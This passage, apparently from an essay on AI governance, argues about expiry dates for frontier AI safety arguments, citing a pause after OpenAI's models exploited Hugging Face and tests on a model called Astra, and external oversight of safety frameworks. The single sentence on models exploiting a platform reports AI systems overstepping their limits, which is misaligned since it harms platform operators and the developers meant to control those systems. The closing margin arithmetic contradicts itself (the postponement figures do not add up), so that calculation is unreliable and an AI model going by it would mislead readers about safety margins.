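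However, OpenAI slowed down after its models exploited Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and after tests suggested that Astra was dangerous. An expiry date requires a company to stop even when nothing has gone wrong, which is harder to justify to investors and customers. The August pause is therefore only modest evidence that a company would respect such a date.

Expiry dates would be more credible if stopping were the default and someone outside the company decided on renewals. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This would make stopping the default during training, but OpenAI was still writing the rules. Outside control is weaker. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, concludes that the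 framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate.

Until then, a developer can allow for postponements when it sets the date on which the safety argument expires. In the 160-hour example, a seven-month jump leaves eight months of the margin. If the argument expires after three months and the developer postpones the date once by another three, two months remain. If the argument instead expired after six months and the developer postponed the date by another six, the model would pass the danger level four months before the new expiry date.
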